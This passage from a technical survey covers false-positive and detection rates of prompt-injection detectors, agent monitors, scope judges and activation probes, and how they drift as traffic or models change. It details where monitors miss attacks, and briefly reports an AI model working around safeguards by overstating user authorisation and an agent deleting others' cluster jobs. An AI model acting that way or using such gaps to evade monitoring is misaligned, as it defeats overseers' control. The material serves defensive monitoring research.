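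Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the harmless NotInject prompts, and ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%. ProtectAI v2 also flagged a user's question about whether they could ignore a warning in their code. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3% of the NotInject prompts, but it caught only 28% of attacks in separate tests.

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard. They gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and it still caught about 77% of attacks.

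This training reduced the errors caused by trigger words but not those caused by unfamiliar formats. Liu found that InjecGuard gives the same scores as PIGuard, the detector that classified "Password updated." as an attack with very high confidence. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. These false alarms would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. Removing the field names from a related set of outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% with little effect on detection. But with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

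NotInject has also become easy for some newer classifiers. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts and Qwen3Guard flagged five, though Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. These are general safety classifiers, so their rates may be low partly because they don't check for injections. *CAPTURE* (2025) made its prompts more realistic by putting trigger words into text suited to particular applications, but a language model still wrote them.

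### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (*PromptShield*, 2025) applied the base-rate argument to injection detectors and concluded that they need an extremely low FPR. A low FPR matters most for a company that screens ordinary chats, since users have little reason to inject instructions into their own conversations. The researchers trained a detector, also called PromptShield, and tested it on about 24,000 cases from datasets not used in its training.

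| FPR | Attacks caught by Prompt Guard | Attacks caught by PromptShield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.4% | 65.3% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 47.5% |

Meta reported that Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% on Meta's own test data. PromptShield did far better than Prompt Guard here, with an AUROC of 0.998, but still missed more than half of the attacks at the strictest setting.

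The figures for the lowest FPRs are uncertain. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test data, which they later said was a mistake. Even if all 24,000 cases had been harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would mean only 12 false positives. The harmless cases were mostly chats, coding problems and standard instruction datasets such as Dolly, so the test provides little evidence about harmless text that resembles an attack.

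Later work has found that a detector's FPR on one kind of text can be a very poor guide to its FPR on another. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in two agent benchmarks. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of those tool outputs, but *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that it flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless security documents, such as white papers and write-ups of hacking competitions. The format of a web page can also affect the FPR. *BrowseSafe++* tested a specialised detector on the same pages as HTML, simplified text and the structure that screen readers use, and reports FPRs between 1.35% and 7.40% across these tests.

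### Seven detectors on harmless security prompts

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, tests detectors on several kinds of harmless text as well as on attacks. They trained three detectors: the simple word-based one and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested four published detectors without retraining them. The test sets are frozen, and published checksums let anyone verify that they haven't changed. In the main comparison, each detector kept the same threshold on every test set.

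The main test measures F1, which combines precision and TPR, on attacks and harmless prompts similar to the training data. A separate stress set contains 1,472 harmless prompts related to security or to instructions for AI models. Of these, 872 come from the public collections LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and Dolly. The researchers chose them by topic, without checking whether any detector flagged them. The other 600 are curated prompts written to resemble attacks. For the test in the last column of the table, the researchers changed the format of some prompts from the stress set.

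| Detector | F1, main test | FPR, public prompts | FPR, curated prompts | FPR, reformatted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
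| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

The figures for the first three detectors are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in the main test, but almost a third of the harmless public prompts related to security. Labelling errors can't explain much of this gap, because an audit of 200 prompts from the stress set found only three that were not clearly harmless.

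Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on all five versions of each detector they had trained, and no version achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of 10% or less on the public prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The lowest FPR in any single run was 12.3%. In the one DeBERTa run they examined closely, 32.1% of the harmless stress prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so the detector would still have flagged most of them after a small increase in the threshold.

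ProtectAI v2 was below the 10% limit on the public prompts, so these results don't show that every injection detector has to make so many errors. Its F1 was too low, but that score isn't strictly comparable because ProtectAI v2 had not been trained on the benchmark's data. Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes the excess false alarms. The evidence is mixed, since ProtectAI v2 was built to detect injections but flagged fewer public prompts than Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

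### Hard negatives helped only on similar text

The obvious remedy is to train on hard negatives, harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks. Shire and Kim added 419 curated hard negatives to the training data and retrained both language models. None of these prompts appeared in the test sets.

| Detector | Curated prompts, before | Curated prompts, after | Public prompts, before | Public prompts, after |
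|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Errors on curated prompts almost disappeared, but most of the errors on public prompts remained. Even DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts could be due to chance. If the operator had tested only on curated prompts, the problem would have looked solved. The researchers call this pattern provenance-sensitive over-defense, because the benefit depended on where the harmless text came from.

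Using 100, 200 or 300 hard negatives instead of 419 made no clear difference on the public prompts. But 419 is only about 1.5% of the training data, so several thousand could still help. The researchers also didn't try hard negatives drawn from the public collections, which might have worked much better.

Whether DeBERTa flagged a prompt depended partly on the prompt's form. It flagged 59.1% of public prompts that assigned the model a persona, set up a fictional scene or told it to run something, compared with 24.7% of the rest. This is unsurprising, because about 15% of the benchmark's attacks use role-play or fiction. The prompt's source had a separate, smaller effect. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18.3% from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly. Some of that difference may be because the training data included paraphrases of other OpenAssistant and Dolly prompts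 but nothing from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

### Changes of format and subject

For the format test, Shire and Kim made three altered versions of each of 333 prompts from the harmless stress set. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of the prompts when they were wrapped in JSON, a data format that many tools return, 79.6% when they were surrounded by extra text, and 91.8% when they had an instruction-like prefix in the style of a system prompt.

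These prompts were already difficult, since DeBERTa flagged 38.3% of the full stress set before any reformatting. An authoritative prefix can also make harmless text look more like a real injection, and no independent annotators checked that the altered prompts were still harmless. The 91.8% figure therefore shows how strongly the detector reacts to formatting but doesn't predict the false positive rate on ordinary documents with headings.

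The domain test used 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each of four fields. DistilBERT flagged 25.4% of the harmless legal texts, which came from a collection of human rights cases, but only 0.2% of the medical texts, 1.0% of the financial texts and 2.9% of the code. The legal figure varied greatly between training runs. DistilBERT also caught only 43.5% of the attacks in code. The word-based detector flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts too, but it caught 91.6% of the attacks in code. An average over the four fields would hide both the false alarms on legal texts and the missed attacks in code.

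A detector's FPR depends on the mix of prompts it receives, so none of these rates is a forecast for a deployed product. If 1% of an application's harmless prompts resembled the public stress prompts and the rest resembled the main test, DeBERTa's overall FPR would be about 1.5%. At a security company where half of the harmless prompts resembled the stress prompts, it would be about 16%. PIDS-Bench also covers only single prompts in English, while an agent may read long documents in several languages over many steps.

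### Testing one source at a time

A random split between training and test data usually puts text from the same source in both. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates a detector's scores. He used 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text to train probes on models' internal activations, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 on the left-out datasets.

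The probe flagged 0.8% of real emails from the Enron company's archive when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. It flagged only 0.4% of Dolly prompts, even when its training data included none of that dataset. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector could guess the label by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source correctly up to 96.6% of the time.

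The matched training that PIDS-Bench did not test has had some success with probes. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, paired attacks in simulated agent runs with two kinds of harmless case. One was the same moment in a run without the injection, and the other kept the attack's formatting but replaced its request with a harmless notice. In applications the probes had trained on, a standard probe flagged a median of 98% of the harmless notices, compared with 11% for a probe trained on the matched cases. The standard probe also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, while the matched-trained probe flagged 33%. Neither probe had trained on such instructions.

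The improvement carried over only partly to attack formats for which the training data had no harmless examples. The new probe flagged 49% of the notices in those formats. In unfamiliar applications, it also caught fewer successful attacks than the standard probe (a median of 74% versus 87%) when each threshold was set to flag 1% of the application's own normal tool outputs. A lower FPR at the default threshold therefore doesn't always mean a better detector.

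For an assistant that reads emails, manuals and code, a test could work like this:

1. Collect harmless documents from the application itself, in the exact format that the detector will read. If there is no live traffic yet, run scripted tasks in a clean test environment and save the tool outputs. Liu did this by replaying the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks. Public attack collections are a poor substitute because, as *MPIDetector* (2026) points out, they typically leave out harmless queries. That study's own harmless images included 1,000 from a yoga dataset, which probably aren't much of a challenge for a detector looking for malicious pop-ups and emails.
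2. Group the documents by source, such as customer emails, product manuals, code repositories and security bulletins. Keep copies, paraphrases and replies with the original so that they don't end up in both training and test data.
3. Leave out one source at a time, train the detector on the others and measure its FPR on the missing source. This gives an idea of what may happen when a user connects a new tool. For sources that the assistant already reads, also measure the FPR on new documents after training on older ones from the same source.
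4. Set the threshold on a sample that matches the application's real mix of documents. Then report the FPR for each source separately, with the number of documents tested, because a low rate on manuals says nothing about security bulletins.
5. Report the share of harmless tasks that the detector would block, since one flagged document can stop a task that involves many.
6. If one source has a high FPR, add harmless examples from it to the training data. Retest on new documents from that source and on every other source, and check that the detector still catches attacks. Repeat the test when the application starts reading new kinds of document.

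## Monitoring agents whose normal behaviour is varied and long

An assistant acts on the emails, manuals and code it reads, so a monitor has to judge what it does as well as what it reads. One run can contain hundreds of actions, and many harmless ones look alarming out of context. For example, a deployment agent reads credentials to log in, and an agent that tidies a project deletes files. Tools and rules also differ between customers. Sending files to an outside server is routine for an agent that publishes a company's website, but could be a serious leak at a hospital.

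The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on whose property it affects. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of that report, describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, which would have been routine. To distinguish this deletion from a routine one, a monitor would have needed to know who owned the jobs.

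### How small error rates add up over a run

Suppose a monitor checks each of the 200 actions in a run, with an FPR of 0.1% per action. If its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run sets off at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Errors in a real run are seldom independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits for any kind of dependence. With n checks at an FPR of p, the share of harmless runs flagged is at least p and at most np (or 100%, if np is larger). At 0.1% per check, that gives:

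| Checks in a run | Runs flagged if errors always coincide | Runs flagged if errors are independent | Runs flagged if errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18.1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.2% | 100% |

Errors usually cluster, because agents often repeat the same command. Clustering doesn't change the total number of false alarms, which averages 0.2 per run in the 200-action example. It changes how many runs share them:

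share of runs flagged = false alarms per run / false alarms per flagged run

If each flagged run contained five false alarms, the monitor would flag 4% of harmless runs instead of 18%.

False positives can also cluster by type of work, which is worse for the people who do that work. Suppose a tenth of runs are server maintenance, with an FPR of 0.91% per action, and the rest have an FPR of 0.01%. The average is still 0.1%, and the monitor flags only about 10% of all harmless runs. But it flags 84% of the maintenance runs, so a customer who uses the agent only for maintenance would find it almost unusable.

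The right unit for the budget depends on what an alarm does. If it only asks the user to approve one action, the number of interruptions matters, and that averages 0.2 per run however the errors cluster. If it stops the run or sends the whole transcript to a reviewer, the operator should set the budget per run.

To flag only 1% of harmless 200-action runs, an operator who treated actions as independent would need an FPR of 0.005% per action, or 1 in 20,000. A simpler method is to record the highest score in each harmless run and apply the quantile rule to those maximums. This accounts for dependence between actions without modelling it, but each run then counts as only one calibration case, however many actions it contains. Long runs also have more chances of a high score, so the operator should check the FPR separately for short and long runs. The operator must also decide in advance whether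 a retry or a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) belongs to the same run.

### A threshold that failed on new tasks

Gao tested monitors under a false-alarm constraint of this kind. The aim was to

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

where t is the threshold and α is the budget. R₁ is the share of cases in which the monitor catches at least one harmful attempt, and R₀ is the share in which it flags at least one safe attempt.

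In the main test, an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B worked through AgentDojo tasks in which a tool result contained an injected instruction. Probes read the agent's activations just after it received the injected text and predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. An attempt counted as safe if the agent did not carry out that goal. Every safe attempt therefore contained a failed attack, so the false-alarm rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

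Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task with the same injection, to stress-test systems that retry. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged even one safe attempt. If the agent obeyed the attacker in only some of the attempts, the case counted towards both rates.

Gao took the highest safe score from each of 100 calibration cases and set thresholds to keep the false positive rate (FPR) within budget with 95% confidence. For a 10% budget, Gao calculated that the probe's FPR would be below 8.9%. On new tasks, the probe flagged 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined the probe with the visible text flagged 15 (20.0%). If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probe would have had a 0.17% chance of flagging 14 or more.

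The two sets used different user tasks but were not separated by suite, AgentDojo's term for a simulated setting such as banking or travel. The threshold therefore failed even though the setting was not entirely new, and a new customer with different tools could easily cause a bigger error.

With a 5% budget, the same probe flagged no safe attempts but caught only 2 of 38 harmful cases. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts but caught no harmful cases.

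Results also differed between suites. At the 5% budget, a monitor that read only the visible text raised false alarms on 2 of the 14 cases (14%) in the suite that simulates the workplace chat program Slack and on none elsewhere, for an overall rate of 2.7%. All the attacks that any of the main monitors caught at this budget were also in the Slack suite. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate an FPR, but the pattern suggests that a single budget for many customers may give some of them more alarms than others.

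Changing the unit changed the results considerably. With a 10% budget and one attempt per case, the text monitor had an FPR of 8.8% and caught 64% of harmful cases. With ten attempts, it had an FPR of 20.0% and caught 58%, even though Gao set a new threshold for each version. The single-attempt TPR ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. An operator whose agent tries each task once can't rely on a threshold or TPR from a test with ten attempts.

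A guarantee with 95% confidence needs at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5% budget and 29 for a 10% budget, by the same calculation as the rule of three. In a second test, with an agent that used customer-management software in a browser, Gao had only 23 independent task templates for calibration, so the procedure set no threshold for either budget. The test data for this agent contained 2,237 recorded actions but only 28 templates with harmless runs, so counting actions would have made the evidence look far stronger than it was.

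Probes did better on single prompts. In tests on high-stakes requests and on predicting refusals, the combined monitors stayed within both budgets and caught 64% to 78% of the positive cases. This contrast is only suggestive, because the tests used different models and targets, and the AgentDojo test covered one small agent and one kind of attack.

### Stopping a run at its first serious mistake

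Some monitors look for mistakes instead of attacks. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to audit teams of agents as they solved maths problems, wrote code and answered open-ended questions. After every step, the auditor reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible.

The auditor looks for the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could have turned failure into success. In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the answer was Bolton, and the managing agent accepted it. A run counts as "safe" in this study if it succeeded without a decisive error, whether or not the agents stayed within their authority.

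Each failed run supplied two training examples. The first stopped just before the decisive error, so the auditor should continue. The second included the error, so the auditor should raise an alarm. The first is a very good hard negative because it differs from the harmful example by a single step.

The trained auditor raised a false alarm on 2.4% of safe runs and identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed ones. The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the faulty step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms on 43.2% of safe ones. The other commercial models, including GPT-4.1, had higher false-alarm rates, and the smallest open models flagged nearly every safe run.

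The general models' FPRs are so high partly because they are measured per run. If runs had ten steps and errors were independent, DeepSeek's 43.2% would correspond to an FPR of about 5.5% per step, and the trained auditor's 2.4% to about 0.24%. An FPR of 5.5% might seem tolerable in a test of single steps.

The comparison favours the trained auditor. It had learned from runs produced by the same process as the test runs, while the general models had only instructions. The general models also answered "continue" or "alarm" directly, without a threshold set on safe runs. Tuning might have removed many of their false alarms, but it might also have made them miss more errors.

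The safe runs also contained unusually few errors because Zhang and colleagues discarded successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that a language model flagged as straying from its goal. Real agents often make a bad call and then recover. A monitor could easily misclassify such a run as failing, so the FPR on live traffic is probably higher than 2.4%.

The 2.4% false-alarm rate is an imprecise estimate even for tidy runs. The test set held about 345 safe and failed runs in total. If half were safe, 2.4% corresponds to four false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 6%. The auditor also did well on an outside benchmark, but that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it can't show whether the low false-alarm rate holds on other data.

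The auditor's lead was smaller on more varied work. The auditor beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 78.9 to 49.3 on coding, but only by 48.7 to 41.8 on open-ended questions, on a score that penalises both missed and misplaced alarms. The study is good evidence that specialised training reduces false alarms on familiar kinds of work, but an operator with many different customers should expect a smaller benefit.

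### Checking actions against what the user allowed

A monitor can also check whether the user allowed an action, however common or rare it is. *ScopeJudge* used language models to decide whether each tool call proposed by a security-testing agent could run. In the tasks, the most direct route to the goal crossed a limit in the user's request, such as an instruction to leave a particular computer alone. Experts found that 7.7% of the calls were out of scope.

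The researchers tested eight judges with different amounts of context. Given only a general policy and the proposed call, the judges had a median true positive rate (TPR) of 0.5%. Adding the user's request raised the TPR to between 60% and 94%. Scanning a computer is a normal part of security testing, so a judge can't identify a prohibited scan without information about which computers are off-limits.

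The table gives some of the results. The last column follows from the TPR, the precision and the 7.7% base rate.

| Judge | What it read besides the policy and the call | TPR | Precision | FPR per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 7.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Whole transcript | 86% | 53% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Request | 94% | 39% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request and earlier calls | 43% | 58% | 2.6% |

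*ScopeJudge* recommends the first of these set-ups when cost matters. The runs averaged about 45 permitted calls, so this judge would wrongly reject about 3.3 calls per run. Having a person settle each one would be very annoying, though an agent could sometimes find another permitted way to do the job. The tasks were built to bring agents close to the limits, so the FPR on routine work may be much lower.

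Giving the judge more context had mixed effects. Providing the whole transcript lowered GLM-5.2's false positive rate slightly, but nearly doubled the cost and exposed the judge to text that an attacker might control. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% of violations when given only the request, but 43% when also given the earlier calls.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be matters of opinion. The five penetration testers who labelled the calls were unanimous on 88.1% of them. When each tester was scored against the majority of the other four, the average F1 was 0.78, while the best judge scored 0.66 against the final labels. The judges therefore still have room to improve, though a perfect score would mean little.

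Checking scope has a big advantage when normal behaviour varies, because the limits change with every request and a rare action can pass if the user asked for it. The operator also doesn't need a separate collection of trusted runs for each customer, which the one-class detector of failed runs required. A rejection can come with a reason that the user can confirm or correct, such as "you asked me not to touch this server".

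But the judge has to infer the scope from a request that is often incomplete. Scope checks also miss mistakes within the permitted scope. The agent that returned Horwich, for example, broke no rule. A detector of unusual behaviour might flag a strange action that the request neither allowed nor forbade, or a run that is making no progress.

None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same runs, so the choice between them is partly a judgement. Checking scope seems clearly better for blocking actions. Measuring unusualness is more useful for choosing which finished runs to read, as with the one-class detectors.

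### Reviewing agent runs at Anthropic

Anthropic uses monitors to review its staff's agent runs after the agents have acted. According to rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds pass through a monitor that reads both the prompt and the model's output. A second stage filters out false positives, and researchers manually review about 50 trajectories a week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, so coverage is probably higher now.

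Reviewing fifty trajectories a week is manageable. It would take 25 hours at half an hour each, which seems realistic for a long transcript.

The second stage is necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare in this traffic. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safeguards, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic reports that such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions and that the model was trying to finish the user's task. The figure excludes anything the monitors missed, but it is hundreds of times lower than the 7.7% in *ScopeJudge*. If 1 action in 10,000 were out of scope and the recommended GLM-5.2 judge had the same TPR and FPR, about 1 in 830 of its alarms would be correct.

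Anthropic's one-off search of about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents shows how large the first stage's output can be. Anthropic says the first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is only 1.9% of the total, but people would need about 770,000 hours to read them at five minutes each. Anthropic used its own models to help analyse them.

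An operator can't calculate an FPR from the 50 weekly reviews without knowing how many harmless runs the monitors read and how many of the 50 were harmless. The reviews also don't show how much real misbehaviour the second stage discards. The operator can measure that by planting realistic misbehaviour in the logs and counting how many planted runs reach a reviewer. If the first stage flags 90% of the planted runs and the second keeps 80% of those, the whole system's TPR is 72%.

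## Keeping a monitor valid as legitimate use changes

An operator who plants misbehaviour in the logs learns how well the monitor works on current traffic with the current version of the model, but both will change. A threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.05% in January may give 0.2% or 0.01% in June without triggering an error message.

### Four changes and the errors they move

| What changes | Invented example | What it moves |
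|---|---|---|
| What legitimate users send | Customers start pasting in whole codebases | FPR |
| How common harm is | More fraudsters sign up | Precision and flag rate |
| What the policy permits | The operator starts to allow exploit development | FPR and TPR, because cases change label |
| The monitored model | A new version replaces the old one | FPR and TPR of a monitor that reads activations or answers |

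The overall FPR can rise when the mix of requests changes, even if the monitor's FPR on each kind of request stays the same. Elections came up in about 0.51% of the US conversations in Anthropic's sample from before the midterms, and the company expected more political questions later. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of election questions and 0.05% of everything else. If the election share rose to 2%, the overall FPR would go from 0.055% to 0.069%, about a quarter higher.

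Product decisions change the traffic too. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the classifier presumably began checking commands from many people who had previously approved each one themselves. The same requests may also arrive in a new format. In Shire and Kim's tests, wrapping harmless prompts in JSON caused many more false alarms.

Traffic can also become easier for the monitor, so that the FPR falls below the budget and the operator can afford a lower threshold.

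A change in how common harm is affects precision but not the FPR. If harmful exchanges in the chatbot example rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, precision would rise from 1.8% to about 15%. A policy change can change the FPR immediately, even if every score stays the same, because it changes which requests count as legitimate. If the operator starts to permit a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the monitor flags 90% of those requests, an FPR of 0.05% becomes 0.14%. The operator then has to relabel the old calibration set before using it again.

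### Gemini's probes on very long prompts

Google DeepMind's January 2026 study of probes for Gemini is the clearest test of how a change in legitimate traffic can affect a monitor. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

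The benign data consisted of ordinary traffic, hard negatives and long inputs. The ordinary traffic included random coding and chat requests with personal details removed. Training requests came from one Google product and test requests from another. None of the prompts used to set the thresholds involved coding, but all of the test prompts did. The hard negatives were harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and synthetic conversations that discuss security over several turns without becoming malicious. The long inputs were ordinary coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

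To compare probes, they took a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for errors on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for errors on hard negatives. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that flagging an occasional security question is acceptable.

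These weights depend on the base rate. In the chatbot example, one point of FPR means about 100,000 false alarms a day and ten points of missed attacks means ten attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. If attacks became ten times as common, the same weights would make each missed attack count as much as only about 1,000. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many. With a weight of 1, the probe they later selected flagged 0.4% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.2% after the change, but missed 70% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, compared with 42%.

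Among probes trained only on short prompts, the FPR on long benign prompts ranged from 0% to 82%:

| How the probe combines its scores for individual tokens | Short coding prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Highest single token (MultiMax, 20 heads) | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
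| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Average weighted by attention, with long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The probe with an FPR of 0% looks perfect on benign traffic alone, but it missed 88% of the long attacks. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 200 tokens is about 0.02% of the text, so it barely changes an average of the token scores. Using the highest token score instead can cause false alarms, because a harmless prompt of that length has 900,000 chances to produce one extreme score. False alarms build up over tokens much as they do over the actions in an agent's run. The size of the problem varied a lot, and another version of MultiMax flagged 7.8% of long benign prompts. The thresholds came from short prompts only, so neither weakness could have shown up in the validation results.

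The fix combines the two approaches. For each window of ten neighbouring tokens, the probe computes an average weighted by attention, then takes the highest of these averages as the score:

score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. A single odd token has less influence because it shares a window with nine others, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. The researchers selected this design for further tests. Training on long prompts gave similar results to training on short ones but cost 22 times as much.

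The new design solved much of the length problem but little of the rest. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, along with the 42% of rewritten attacks. It flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives and 11.5% of the multi-turn ones, although the second figure appears to be only seven conversations out of 61. The 1.2% rate on long benign prompts comes from about ten false alarms among 812 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.3%. Even the low end is far above a false-alarm budget of 0.05%. The long prompts were also artificial and all about code, so a law firm that pastes in thousands of pages of contracts could get a very different rate.

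### When the monitored model changes

A probe learns what harmful requests look like in one model's activations, and a new version of the model may represent the same requests differently. A monitor that reads only the user's text doesn't have this problem, but one that reads the model's answers may, because a new version writes differently.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept probes fixed while changing the models they monitored. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, mostly left the probes working. Fine-tuning, or further training, often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while those that predict whether a model will comply or refuse were fairly stable. Duan recommends rechecking every probe after fine-tuning by default.

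*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines a probe's threshold rather than its general accuracy. With the amount of fine-tuning held equal, safety training changed the error rates at a fixed threshold more than general training did. A developer could therefore improve a model's refusals and shift its monitor's error rates in the same release. Not every update causes a large shift. When the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B replaced the base version, the false positive rate at the fixed threshold stayed within a factor of two.

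A reference set of normal runs can become outdated in the same way. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with their detector of silent failures, which measures how far an agent's activations are from those of trusted successful runs. They changed only the agent's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. The original agent always chose the most probable token, and the changed one sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

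| Agent | Reference runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.818 |
| Changed | Original | 0.793 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.814 |

Using the old reference reduced accuracy slightly, and a new one restored nearly all of it. This is the expected pattern, but the test was very small. The changed agent completed 150 runs, which were three attempts at the same set of airline tasks, and 41 succeeded. With so few successes, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.07 either way, nearly three times the drop. Comparing two references on the same runs is more precise, but not enough to be sure of a difference of 0.02. Some of the recovery may also be an artefact, if the new reference contained the successful runs it was used to score, as it did in the study's comparison with a supervised probe.

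AUROC is also the wrong measure for this purpose. If a new model version raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but the FPR at the old threshold could rise from 1% to 50%. An operator should measure the FPR at the old threshold after every update, even if AUROC hasn't changed.

### Charting the flags

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 benign cases a day at an FPR of 0.05%. It raises 50 false alarms on an average day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is

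√(100,000 × 0.0005 × 0.9995) ≈ 7.1

A control chart plots the daily count of flags with limits three standard deviations above and below the average, which here are about 29 and 71. Chance alone would put the count outside those limits roughly once a year, so a day with 80 flags or a day with 20 is worth investigating. The low count may mean that part of the monitor has stopped running.

The chart catches large changes quickly. If the FPR doubled, the count would almost certainly pass 71 on the first day. But if the FPR rose by a fifth, to 60 flags a day, the chart would take about two weeks on average to show it. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small changes faster. Each day the operator adds the day's flag count minus 55 to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. With an alarm at a total of 35, the CUSUM detects the rise to 60 in about a week.

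Flags from the same person tend to cluster, which widens the limits. With the design effect of 5.9 from the earlier sampling example, the limits would be about 0 and 102, making the lower one useless. Counting flagged accounts instead of flags reduces the problem. Setting the limits from the variation over past weeks is also sensible, as is charting the rate rather than the count if traffic drops at weekends.

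An operator can't tell from the number of flags alone why it rose. Suppose it goes from 50 to 80. Attackers may have sent 33 harmful requests, of which the monitor caught 90%, or a new security customer may have sent 1,500 harmless requests, of which the monitor wrongly flagged 2%. Either would add about 30 flags. In the first case the operator should leave the threshold alone or lower it, and in the second they may need to raise it or retrain the monitor. Someone has to read the flags to find out which happened, and reading all 80 at five minutes each takes less than seven hours.

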